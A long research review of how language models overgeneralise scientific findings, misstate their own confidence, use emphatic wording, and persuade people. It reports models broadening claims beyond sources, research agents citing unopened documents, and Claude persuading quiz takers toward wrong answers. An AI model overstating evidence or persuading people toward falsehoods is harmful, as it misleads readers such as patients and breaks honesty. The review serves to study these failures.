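When a model summarises a scientific paper, the text contains the evidence and usually the researchers' own careful wording of it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The originals were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

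- It can drop the quantity or the group, so that "51 of the 60 participants had no side effects" becomes "patients tolerate the drug".
- It can move a result from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug was effective" becomes "the drug is effective".
- It can turn a finding into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

Two coders recorded whether each text contained at least one conclusion of these kinds, which Peters and Chin-Yee call "generalised". A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the first two. The most common change was from a quantified claim to one with no quantity.

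Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The next table gives the figures for summaries of those abstracts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
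| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The changes systematically favoured generalisation. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 70B added a generalised conclusion to 71 summaries whose originals had none, and omitted the original's generalised conclusion in only 2.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries and report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Their own counts make this doubtful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added a generalised conclusion in 22 cases and removed one in 2. If it were equally likely to do either, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. Claude still overgeneralised less than most of the other models.

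For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people, because *NEJM Journal Watch* had published expert summaries of the same 100 studies. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

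Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves write that the models' summaries were almost five times "as likely" as the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion, when it was the odds that were 4.85 times as high. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 83% of the models' summaries did, which is well under twice the experts' share.

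Peters and Chin-Yee note that *Journal Watch* authors are experts writing for other experts, and that press offices may exaggerate more. In a small example from Peters's own university, Utrecht, the announcement *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* states that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether they were wrong, and 73 points was the increase for the worst model with the worst prompt.

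### Prompts and temperature

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to write generalised conclusions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Across the summaries of abstracts, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they have not tested this explanation. A prompt that told models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall.

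Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, mattered more. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models overgeneralise more than older ones, but they reached most of the newer ones through websites that do not disclose the temperature, which could affect the comparison. Temperature can't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B did worst of all at a known setting of 0.7. But the trend was not uniform, because ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older ChatGPT-4o.

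### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but disputes what they mean. He argues that abstracts are short and cautious by design, that discussion sections routinely go much further, and that readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, which takes some generalisation. In his view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but it can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

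Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that some generalisations are warranted, and that science and its communication need them. They compared summaries with the original text and did not judge whether any particular conclusion was justified, arguing that a person who asks only for a summary should get the paper's conclusions and not the model's extensions of them.

This is a good reply where a model saw only the abstract, because the discussion section might have justified a broader claim but the model had not read it. The reply works less well for the smallest changes. One abstract reported that surgery for obesity "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated", and the coders counted this as a generalisation, though few readers would object to it. They counted Llama 3.3 70B's summary of a diabetes trial in the same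 way. That abstract reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, a change that could affect a prescription.

The original text is also an imperfect standard for calibration, because a summary that faithfully repeats a paper's overstatement misinforms the reader. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% contained a generalised conclusion, and some of those conclusions may have gone beyond the evidence.

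How much the small changes matter depends on how people read them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions written as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". A generic is a claim about a whole category with no quantity, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Laypeople took the generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. A patient may therefore see a claim about nearly everyone in a sentence that a scientist considers a harmless abbreviation. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the generics even higher ratings than laypeople did. This makes it unlikely that models write generics because they treat them as modest claims, although ratings are only indirect evidence about how a model writes.

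### Claims that become stronger as well as broader

The coding by Peters and Chin-Yee mostly concerns how widely a claim applies, so it would not catch a summary that changed "well tolerated" to "incredibly well tolerated". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well models support clinical claims with quotations, uses a finer classification. It separates claims that raise the strength or certainty of the quoted statement, extend it to a wider population, or turn an association into a cause. Suppose a guideline states that doctors may consider a drug for adults over 65. "Doctors should use it for adults over 65" raises the strength, and "Doctors may consider it for adults" widens the population. A claim about something the quotation doesn't address is an unsupported addition, not an overstatement. The first category combines intensifiers with certainty markers, so counting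 these errors would not show whether models overstate degree or only certainty.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) tested something closer to emphatic wording. It gave two models a cautious paragraph and the data behind its numbers, and asked them to make the paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions departed from the evidence. GPT-4o-mini added 54 superlatives and removed hedges from every paragraph. The word "compelling" encouraged these changes, so the result does not show what models do when nobody asks for persuasion. The instruction did not include a request for stronger claims, though, and the models had the data to check their wording against. Rules against unsupported changes eliminated the added superlatives, but at least 60% of the revisions still departed from the evidence, largely because the models kept removing hedges.

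### Newer models and reports from many sources

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from 2025 or earlier. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He used a single article and calls the check anecdotal.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) examines a related problem in newer systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. In the paper, a claim is "smoothed" when the cited documents partly support it but the claim is stronger or broader than they warrant. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A third model then rated the claim from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard claims rated 3 or more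 as materially misleading.

On a set of 65 research questions, the share of claims with such a rating was 27% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a person who rated a sample of the claims agreed with only 62% of the model's ratings of 3 or more. The systems also rank very differently than in the earlier study, where Claude was more faithful than the GPT models. The tasks differ too much to show whether the models have changed, but a model that summarises one abstract faithfully may overstate the findings of twenty papers.

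Some of the overstatement was in the choice of words. Singha Roy and colleagues found phrases such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach" in claims whose sources used more cautious wording. One report described a method as one that "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only reduces. Other claims left out the conditions under which a result held, or combined separate findings into an untested conclusion. Questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising tended to produce more smoothing, perhaps because they pushed the system to choose one.

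Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were short extracts. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents, with or without instructions to match their claims to the evidence.

| Share of claims rated 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, original prompt | 29% | 61% |
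| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents, original prompt | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Sonnet 5 still overstated half of its claims when it had every document, so missing evidence was only part of the problem. The instructions helped most when the model also had the documents. In the earlier study, by contrast, the accuracy prompt made most models' summaries broader, even though the prompt included the whole text.

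## Whether the wording fits the model's own confidence

People often ask chatbots factual questions without supplying a document. Researchers then have no text to check the answer against, but they can still compare how sure the answer sounds with how sure the model is. In tests from 2024 to 2026, the two were only weakly related. Models stated nearly everything flatly unless asked to hedge, and when asked, they often hedged the wrong claims. The size of the mismatch depends on how researchers estimate a model's confidence, which they can't observe directly.

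### Estimating how sure the model is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If nearly all the probability after "The bridge opened in" goes to "1932", the model is in one sense confident. But token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the fact, so a model that divides its probability between "1932" and "March 1932" looks unsure, although both give the same year. Duan and colleagues note that some measures of this kind count harmless variation in wording as uncertainty.

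Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count how many of the answers agree. This needs only the text of the answers, and differences in wording don't matter. However, it takes a lot of compute, and a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time. The method would correctly record high confidence, but a reader who took agreement as a sign of truth would be misled.

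The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, but the percentage is also generated text, so it can have the same faults as the words. Ulmer and colleagues found that 100% is exceptionally common in newspaper articles, and 50% in books and Reddit comments, so a model that writes "100%" may partly be repeating a common phrase. Ghafouri and colleagues adjust stated scores with Platt's method, which fits a curve relating the scores to actual outcomes. The adjusted score is then partly an estimate of accuracy, not purely a measure of the model's own confidence.

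These methods can disagree about the same text. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, which studied models that write out long working before they answer. They estimated confidence in each step of the working from token probabilities, from those probabilities combined with the model's internal activations, and from repeated sampling. For the sampling estimate, they restarted the model ten times just before a step and counted how many continuations were consistent with that step. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

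| Model and questions | Accuracy | How sure the working sounds | Token probabilities | With internal activations | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, olympiad mathematics | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B, olympiad mathematics | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, expert questions | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, expert questions | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

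DeepSeek's working in mathematics sounds too sure when compared with two of the confidence estimates, but not sure enough when compared with the estimate from token probabilities. The level of the token estimate is partly arbitrary, because Gani and colleagues divide a raw number with no upper limit by 8 and cap the result at 1. The choice of estimate also affects which model looks better. Averaged over five sets of questions, DeepSeek's wording was more faithful than QwQ's by the first two estimates and less faithful by repeated sampling.

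### Scoring how sure the answer sounds

The simplest way to score the wording is with a lexicon, a list of markers with a value for each. In the list that Duan and colleagues compiled, "likely" has a value of 0.66 and "possibly" 0.38, and they average the values when an answer contains several markers. A lexicon cannot score a flat statement such as "The bridge opened in 1932", which sounds confident but contains no marker.

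A judge model is a second language model that scores an answer as a person might. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) used a judge to estimate "decisiveness", the probability a reader would give to a claim from its wording alone. Judges do well with stock phrases. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sentences with "likely" an average score of 0.71, while the median among Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey participants was 0.70. The same judge did less well on 800 texts of various lengths, where its scores had a 0.68 correlation with people's ratings. The seven other judges tested had lower correlations.

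Those 800 texts come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who used them to train an assertiveness rater. Fourteen people scored the texts, which included newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and arguments by language models. The best rater in their original comparison, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on these scores, had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. Liu and Cohan put its usual error at about 0.72 on a standardised scale, but the error rose to an average of 1.08 on sources missing from its training.

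A passage that people rate 7 out of 10 for assertiveness doesn't necessarily give them the impression of a 70% chance. Researchers can therefore use these ratings to test whether assertiveness rises with the model's confidence, but not whether a particular rating is too high for that confidence.

### "Definitely" when six answers in ten agree

Suppose somebody asks a model when a bridge opened, and it replies, "It definitely opened in 1932." A researcher repeats the question ten times. Six answers give 1932 and four give other years. Yona and colleagues define confidence as the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the original, and faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence:

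$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{4}{10} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{faithfulness} = 1 - \lvert \text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence} \rvert$$

For an answer with several claims, they average the gaps. The next table compares four ways to word the answer, using plausible values for decisiveness.

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| It definitely opened in 1932. | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| It opened in 1932. | 0.95 | 0.65 |
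| It probably opened in 1932. | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Perhaps it opened in 1932. | 0.48 | 0.88 |

Deleting "definitely" barely helps, because the sentence still sounds almost certain without it. The scores would be the same if the bridge had in fact opened in 1931, since faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is true.

If six out of ten answers agree, the model's long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. That range rules out "definitely" but is too wide to choose between "probably" and "perhaps". The confidence estimate also depends on what counts as a contradiction. If the other four answers had been "in the early 1930s", none of them would contradict 1932, and the estimate would be 1.

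These studies measure certainty markers, and their method would not transfer easily to degree intensifiers. If ten answers call a drug "well tolerated" and one of them adds "incredibly", none of the answers contradicts the others, so the confidence estimate is 1 whether or not "incredibly" is accurate. Intensifiers may affect an assertiveness rater's scores, but each score covers a whole passage and doesn't show which words produced it.

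### The first results, from 2024

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' questions. They compared each answer with 20 repeated answers to the same question. With a standard prompt, none of the models hedged, although their repeated answers sometimes varied a great deal.

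The study's main score averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model cannot do well simply by being confident most of the time. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. With the standard prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but adding example answers to the prompt lowered it to 0.53.

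Leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). That paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but this is true only if the wording is extreme. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 \lvert d - c \rvert \, dc = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

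where $c$ is the model's confidence. For $d = 1$ this gives 0.5, but for $d = 0.7$ it gives 0.71. A model that wrote "probably" in every answer would therefore do slightly better than Gemini Ultra did, and one that always sounded 50% sure would get 0.75. A score of 0.7 is no evidence that a model hedges in the right places. The better evidence in the 2024 study is a direct comparison of decisiveness with confidence, which found only a weak correlation even in two of the best-performing cases.

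Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 classify political statements as true or false, explain each decision and state how certain it was. The correlation between its adjusted certainty and the assertiveness of its explanations was 0.3. They then asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of explanations. For these explanations, the correlation between certainty and people's ratings was 0.15, and the correlation between certainty and the trained rater's scores was 0.05.

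The survey exaggerates the mismatch because about two-thirds of those explanations were GPT-4o's rewrites of GPT-4's originals. GPT-4o rewrote each original once to sound more assertive and once to sound less so, regardless of certainty, which would weaken any existing relationship. For the originals alone, the correlations were 0.19 with people's ratings and 0.14 with the rater's scores, and neither was statistically significant. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 sounds too assertive when it is unsure, but they acknowledge that they mainly tested whether assertiveness and certainty rise together, not whether the level of assertiveness is right.

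### The same questions in different conversations

In 2025, Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions while the models played roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. When the role-play involved a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed some degree of certainty, often with both a verbal marker and a percentage. In a neutral setting, most used only one or neither.

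The calibration error was as high as 44%. This figure compares stated percentages with the share of right answers, so it measures neither the models' choice of words nor their internal confidence. For the words, Ulmer and colleagues tested whether strengtheners went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, using a statistic called Yule's Y. In its standard form,

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

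where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a hedge. The value is 1 if strengtheners appear only in right answers and hedges only in wrong ones, and −1 in the opposite case. The models' results covered the whole range, even though the questions were identical in every role-play.

$Y$ can easily take extreme values when a model rarely hedges. Suppose a model uses strengtheners in 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and hedges only once, in a wrong answer. Then $c$ is 0 and $Y$ is 1, its maximum, despite the 50 wrong answers. A second hedge, in a right answer, would reduce $Y$ to about 0.27. With 250 questions per role-play, some of the variation may therefore be due to chance.

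A model may use some markers because they were common in its training text rather than because they fit its confidence. Ulmer and colleagues found that the markers most frequent in large collections of human text also tended to be frequent in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, but they could not establish whether the models had trained on those collections. Preference training may also bias models against hedging, since reward models in some studies scored hedged statements below plain ones.

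### Markers that only the model uses consistently

All these tests require a model to use each marker as readers understand it. A less demanding standard requires only consistent use. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, and only then, would mislead most readers. But someone who knew the habit could work out the model's confidence, and software could replace "perhaps" with a better word. Yeh and colleagues, for example, have developed a method that rewrites answers to fit a calibrated estimate of confidence.

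Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested how consistently models use each marker by measuring how often answers containing it were right. They used seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of questions on subjects such as law, medicine and school mathematics. When they used a marker's accuracy on one part of a set to predict its accuracy on another part, the average error was 8 percentage points. When they predicted its accuracy on a different set, the error rose to 18 points. For GPT-4o, it rose from 9 to 12 points.

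The order of the markers by accuracy also varied between sets. If answers with "fairly certain" were more accurate than those with "likely" in one set, they often were not in another. The average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21.

For the results on order, Liu and colleagues excluded markers that a model had used fewer than ten times, but ten uses is still a small sample. If seven of ten answers with a marker are right, the marker's true accuracy could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a minimum of 100 uses. The correlation was again 0.21, so rare markers don't explain the unstable order. However, the differences in accuracy between markers within a set shrank by more than a third, so some of those differences were probably noise from the rare markers.

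### How much the "very likely" result can bear

Duan and colleagues fitted a value of 0.36 to GPT-4o's "very likely", using the model's answers to 300 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The prompt asked for uncertainty expressions from a list. The value does not mean that the model was right only 36% of the time when it used the phrase.

Seven other expressions in GPT-4o's table, including "because", "can" and "typically", have exactly the same value as "very likely". Every value in the table is also a multiple of 1/31, to the three decimal places given. Measured accuracies would be unlikely to form this pattern, which looks more like the result of a fitting procedure that moved the values in small equal steps and then rescaled them.

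The table doesn't list how many times each marker was used, and the values for all 23 expressions come from just 300 answers. The values for GPT-3.5 on medical questions are even harder to believe, with 1.000 for "most likely" but 0.008 for "highly likely". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that rare markers produce unstable values. They tried to reduce the problem by pushing the values of similar expressions closer together, but "most likely" and "highly likely" remained far apart.

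The study is better evidence that markers as a whole carry some information. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the fitted values for GPT-4o rank the right one higher about 70% of the time on SciQ and 57% of the time on trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. Values fitted to one model's SciQ answers also worked moderately well for other models, at 60% to 72%.

### One word, different levels of confidence

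In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested how consistently markers matched the models' own confidence. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 collections and told them to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence from 20 further answers. A marker's value was the average confidence of the sentences containing it. The next table shows some values for Qwen3-32B.

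| Marker | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (obscure people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was much higher when it used "possibly" in an answer to a science question than when it used "likely" in an answer to a hard factual one. To infer the model's confidence from the word, a reader would therefore need to know both how the model usually uses it and how difficult that kind of question was for the model.

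The differences are too large to be noise. Liu and Cohan excluded markers with fewer than ten uses, and the remaining values are based on an average of 303 sentences each for Qwen3-32B, 498 for Llama 3.1 8B and 524 for GPT-5. Some markers were much rarer than average, but given the spread of the individual scores, even ten uses would be enough to estimate the 0.57 for "likely" to within about 10 points of its true value.

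If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, Qwen3-32B's use of the word overstated its confidence by 13 points on SimpleQA and understated it by 26 on SciQ. Liu and Cohan found more generally that the gap between a marker's usual meaning and the model's confidence tended to be widest for markers that went with high confidence. So part of the problem is needless hedging, at least when the prompt asks for hedges.

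Some individual results expose weaknesses in the measurements. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet its confidence was estimated at 1. Perhaps the repeated answers were equally noncommittal, so none contradicted the first. The software that extracted the markers also counted "often" in a GPT-5 sentence about algae, although "often" describes frequency, not the model's confidence.

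When the absence of a hedge was counted as a marker, the order of the markers was fairly stable across collections, with rank correlations of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.03. The correlation did not fall for two of the 13 models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the others, whether a sentence contained a hedge was a more reliable sign of confidence than which hedge it was. Even that sign can fail. On SciQ, GPT-5's sentences without a hedge had an average confidence of 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for those with "most likely".

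## Emphatic words in model prose and their effect on readers

Researchers have counted emphatic words in reviews, abstracts, essays and speeches, and the results depend heavily on the human writing used for comparison. Models use some emphatic forms more than people do, yet ChatGPT's essays contain fewer expressions of certainty than students' essays. Experiments on readers have more consistent results, but they mostly concern how sure or persuasive a text sounds, not words of degree such as "incredibly".

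### Scientific writing before and after ChatGPT

The largest counts of emphatic words compare texts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. In reviews for a major AI conference in 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before, 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable". Reviews for the *Nature* journals showed no such shift.

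Liang also lists 100 adverbs that are disproportionately common in AI-written reviews compared with human ones. When Liang used adverbs to estimate how much of a set of reviews came from a model, the estimates were near zero before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. But in tests on mixtures of known composition, adverbs gave less accurate estimates than adjectives did, so they are apparently a weaker sign of model prose than words like "meticulous".

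An adverb can be typical of models without being emphatic. *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 820,000 abstracts, in which "primarily", "thoroughly" and "particularly" became much more frequent in computer science after November 2022. Of the three, only "thoroughly" is clearly emphatic. "Primarily" is closer to "largely", and may make a claim more cautious.

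Much of the change looks like a move towards formality. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. Among the words that changed most, "then" and "good" declined while "subsequently" and "comprehensive" rose. To check that models could be responsible, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from before ChatGPT, using prompts that their colleagues and students used for their own writing. They concluded from the two comparisons that language models had caused the changes.

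### The same text before and after a rewrite

Comparing years has the drawback that the subjects of papers change too. A rewrite keeps the subject fixed. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, gave four models 1,500 persuasive English texts by people, taken from news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates. For each linguistic feature they calculated

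$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_{\Delta}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change from the human text to the model's version and $s_{\Delta}$ is the standard deviation of the changes. A $d$ of 0.5 means that the average change is half as large as its typical variation from text to text.

When GPT-4.1 Mini was asked to make a text more persuasive, superlative adverbs ("most", "best") rose by 0.50 on this measure and comparative ones ("more", "faster") by 0.49. When it was asked only to paraphrase the text without changing its persuasiveness, superlatives rose by 0.19, which suggests that it exaggerates mainly on request. Gemma 3 27B's superlatives rose almost as much when it paraphrased (0.39) as when it was asked to be more persuasive (0.44). For Llama 3.3 70B, superlative adverbs were not among the twenty features that changed most under any of the prompts. The human baseline was already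 emphatic, because the researchers chose texts that tried to persuade. Models can also tone a text down when asked. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemma used "might" more often when asked to make the persuasion subtler.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' edits with revisions by 86 university students, who wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Three models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the same drafts and comments. The models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language.

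In one of their examples, an edit also changed how certain the writer sounded. A student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also deleted "lingering" and "persistent", which had made the student's objections sound stronger, so the edit made the conclusion sound more certain while weakening the case for it.

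### "Not X, but Y"

Emphasis can come from a construction instead of a word. "This is not a course. It is a journey" replaces a modest description with a grander one. Classical rhetoric calls such self-correction epanorthosis. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counts "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" in texts by three Claude models and by people. The table gives the number per 10,000 words.

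| Genre | People | Claude models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Only the results for speeches and informal answers reached statistical significance, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons. The samples are very small. The 1.3 for informal answers comes from 21 extracts of a few hundred words each, so it probably represents a single instance. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and other orators of their time or somewhat later, so they are a baseline for grand oratory but hardly for a speech at a modern conference.

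The counting program also makes more mistakes with human text. In a hand-checked Italian sample, 82% of the constructions it flagged in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text, where "not" and "but" usually mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version had the same error rates, the true figures for speeches would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, a ratio of nearly 11 instead of 2.2. For informal answers, they would be about 1.1 and 1.4, and most of the gap would disappear. The finding that models overuse the construction in speeches therefore seems more reliable than the finding that they underuse it in conversation.

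### Essays by ChatGPT and by students

Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, compared argumentative essays by ChatGPT with essays by British university students. ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers, which made its essays more impersonal. Their "boosters" are words that express certainty, such as "clearly", so they correspond roughly to strengtheners rather than intensifiers.

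ChatGPT's essays had fewer emphatic words than the students' essays, which is evidence against the view that models simply emphasise more than people do. The result is consistent with the finding by Yona and colleagues that models rarely hedge unless asked, since an essay of flat statements can still sound very sure. Students also argue in the first person about matters they care about, so the difference may be due as much to how students write as to how the model does.

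### What a count leaves out

A model that often writes "incredibly" is miscalibrated only if it uses the word for things that are not extreme. Suppose people describe 1,000 products, 100 of them extreme, and use "incredibly" for 50 of the extreme ones. Two models also describe 1,000 products each, and both use the word 150 times. The first describes 300 extreme products and uses the word for half of them, as people do. The second describes 100 extreme products and 200 middling ones, and uses the word for half of each group. Both models use "incredibly" three times as often as people do, but only the second uses it for products that are not extreme.

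Peer reviews may be a real case of this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-written reviews for the 2026 round of the conference that Liang studied gave scores a point higher on average than human reviews. If a reviewing model writes "commendable" more often than human reviewers but also gives higher scores, the word may fit its judgment, in which case the fault is in the judgment. Rewrites avoid part of this difficulty because the original and the new version describe the same thing, so an added superlative changes the claim. But comparing the two versions doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

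Word lists cause further errors. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) counts boosters, maximizers and hedges in conversations. Its "boosters" are adverbs that mark a high degree, a different meaning from Jiang and Hyland's, and its "maximizers" mark the top of a scale, such as "completely". The fifteen boosters include "so", "right" and "well". But "so" is an intensifier in "so expensive" and a connective in "so I'd choose New Zealand", and "right" in "that's right" intensifies nothing. "Largely" is listed as both a booster and a hedge, and "almost" counts as a hedge even in "almost no". "Incredibly" and "definitely" are on none of the lists.

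### Models against paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues used these lists to explain the results of an experiment on persuasion. In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 354 were persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired a true answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

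Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question by text chat with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful persuaders earned a further £10. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

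Compliance is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for.

| | Claude | Human persuaders | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

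Compliance is an imperfect measure of persuasion, since people working alone got 70.2% of the answers right and would often have agreed with an honest persuader anyway. Accuracy is easier to interpret. It rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

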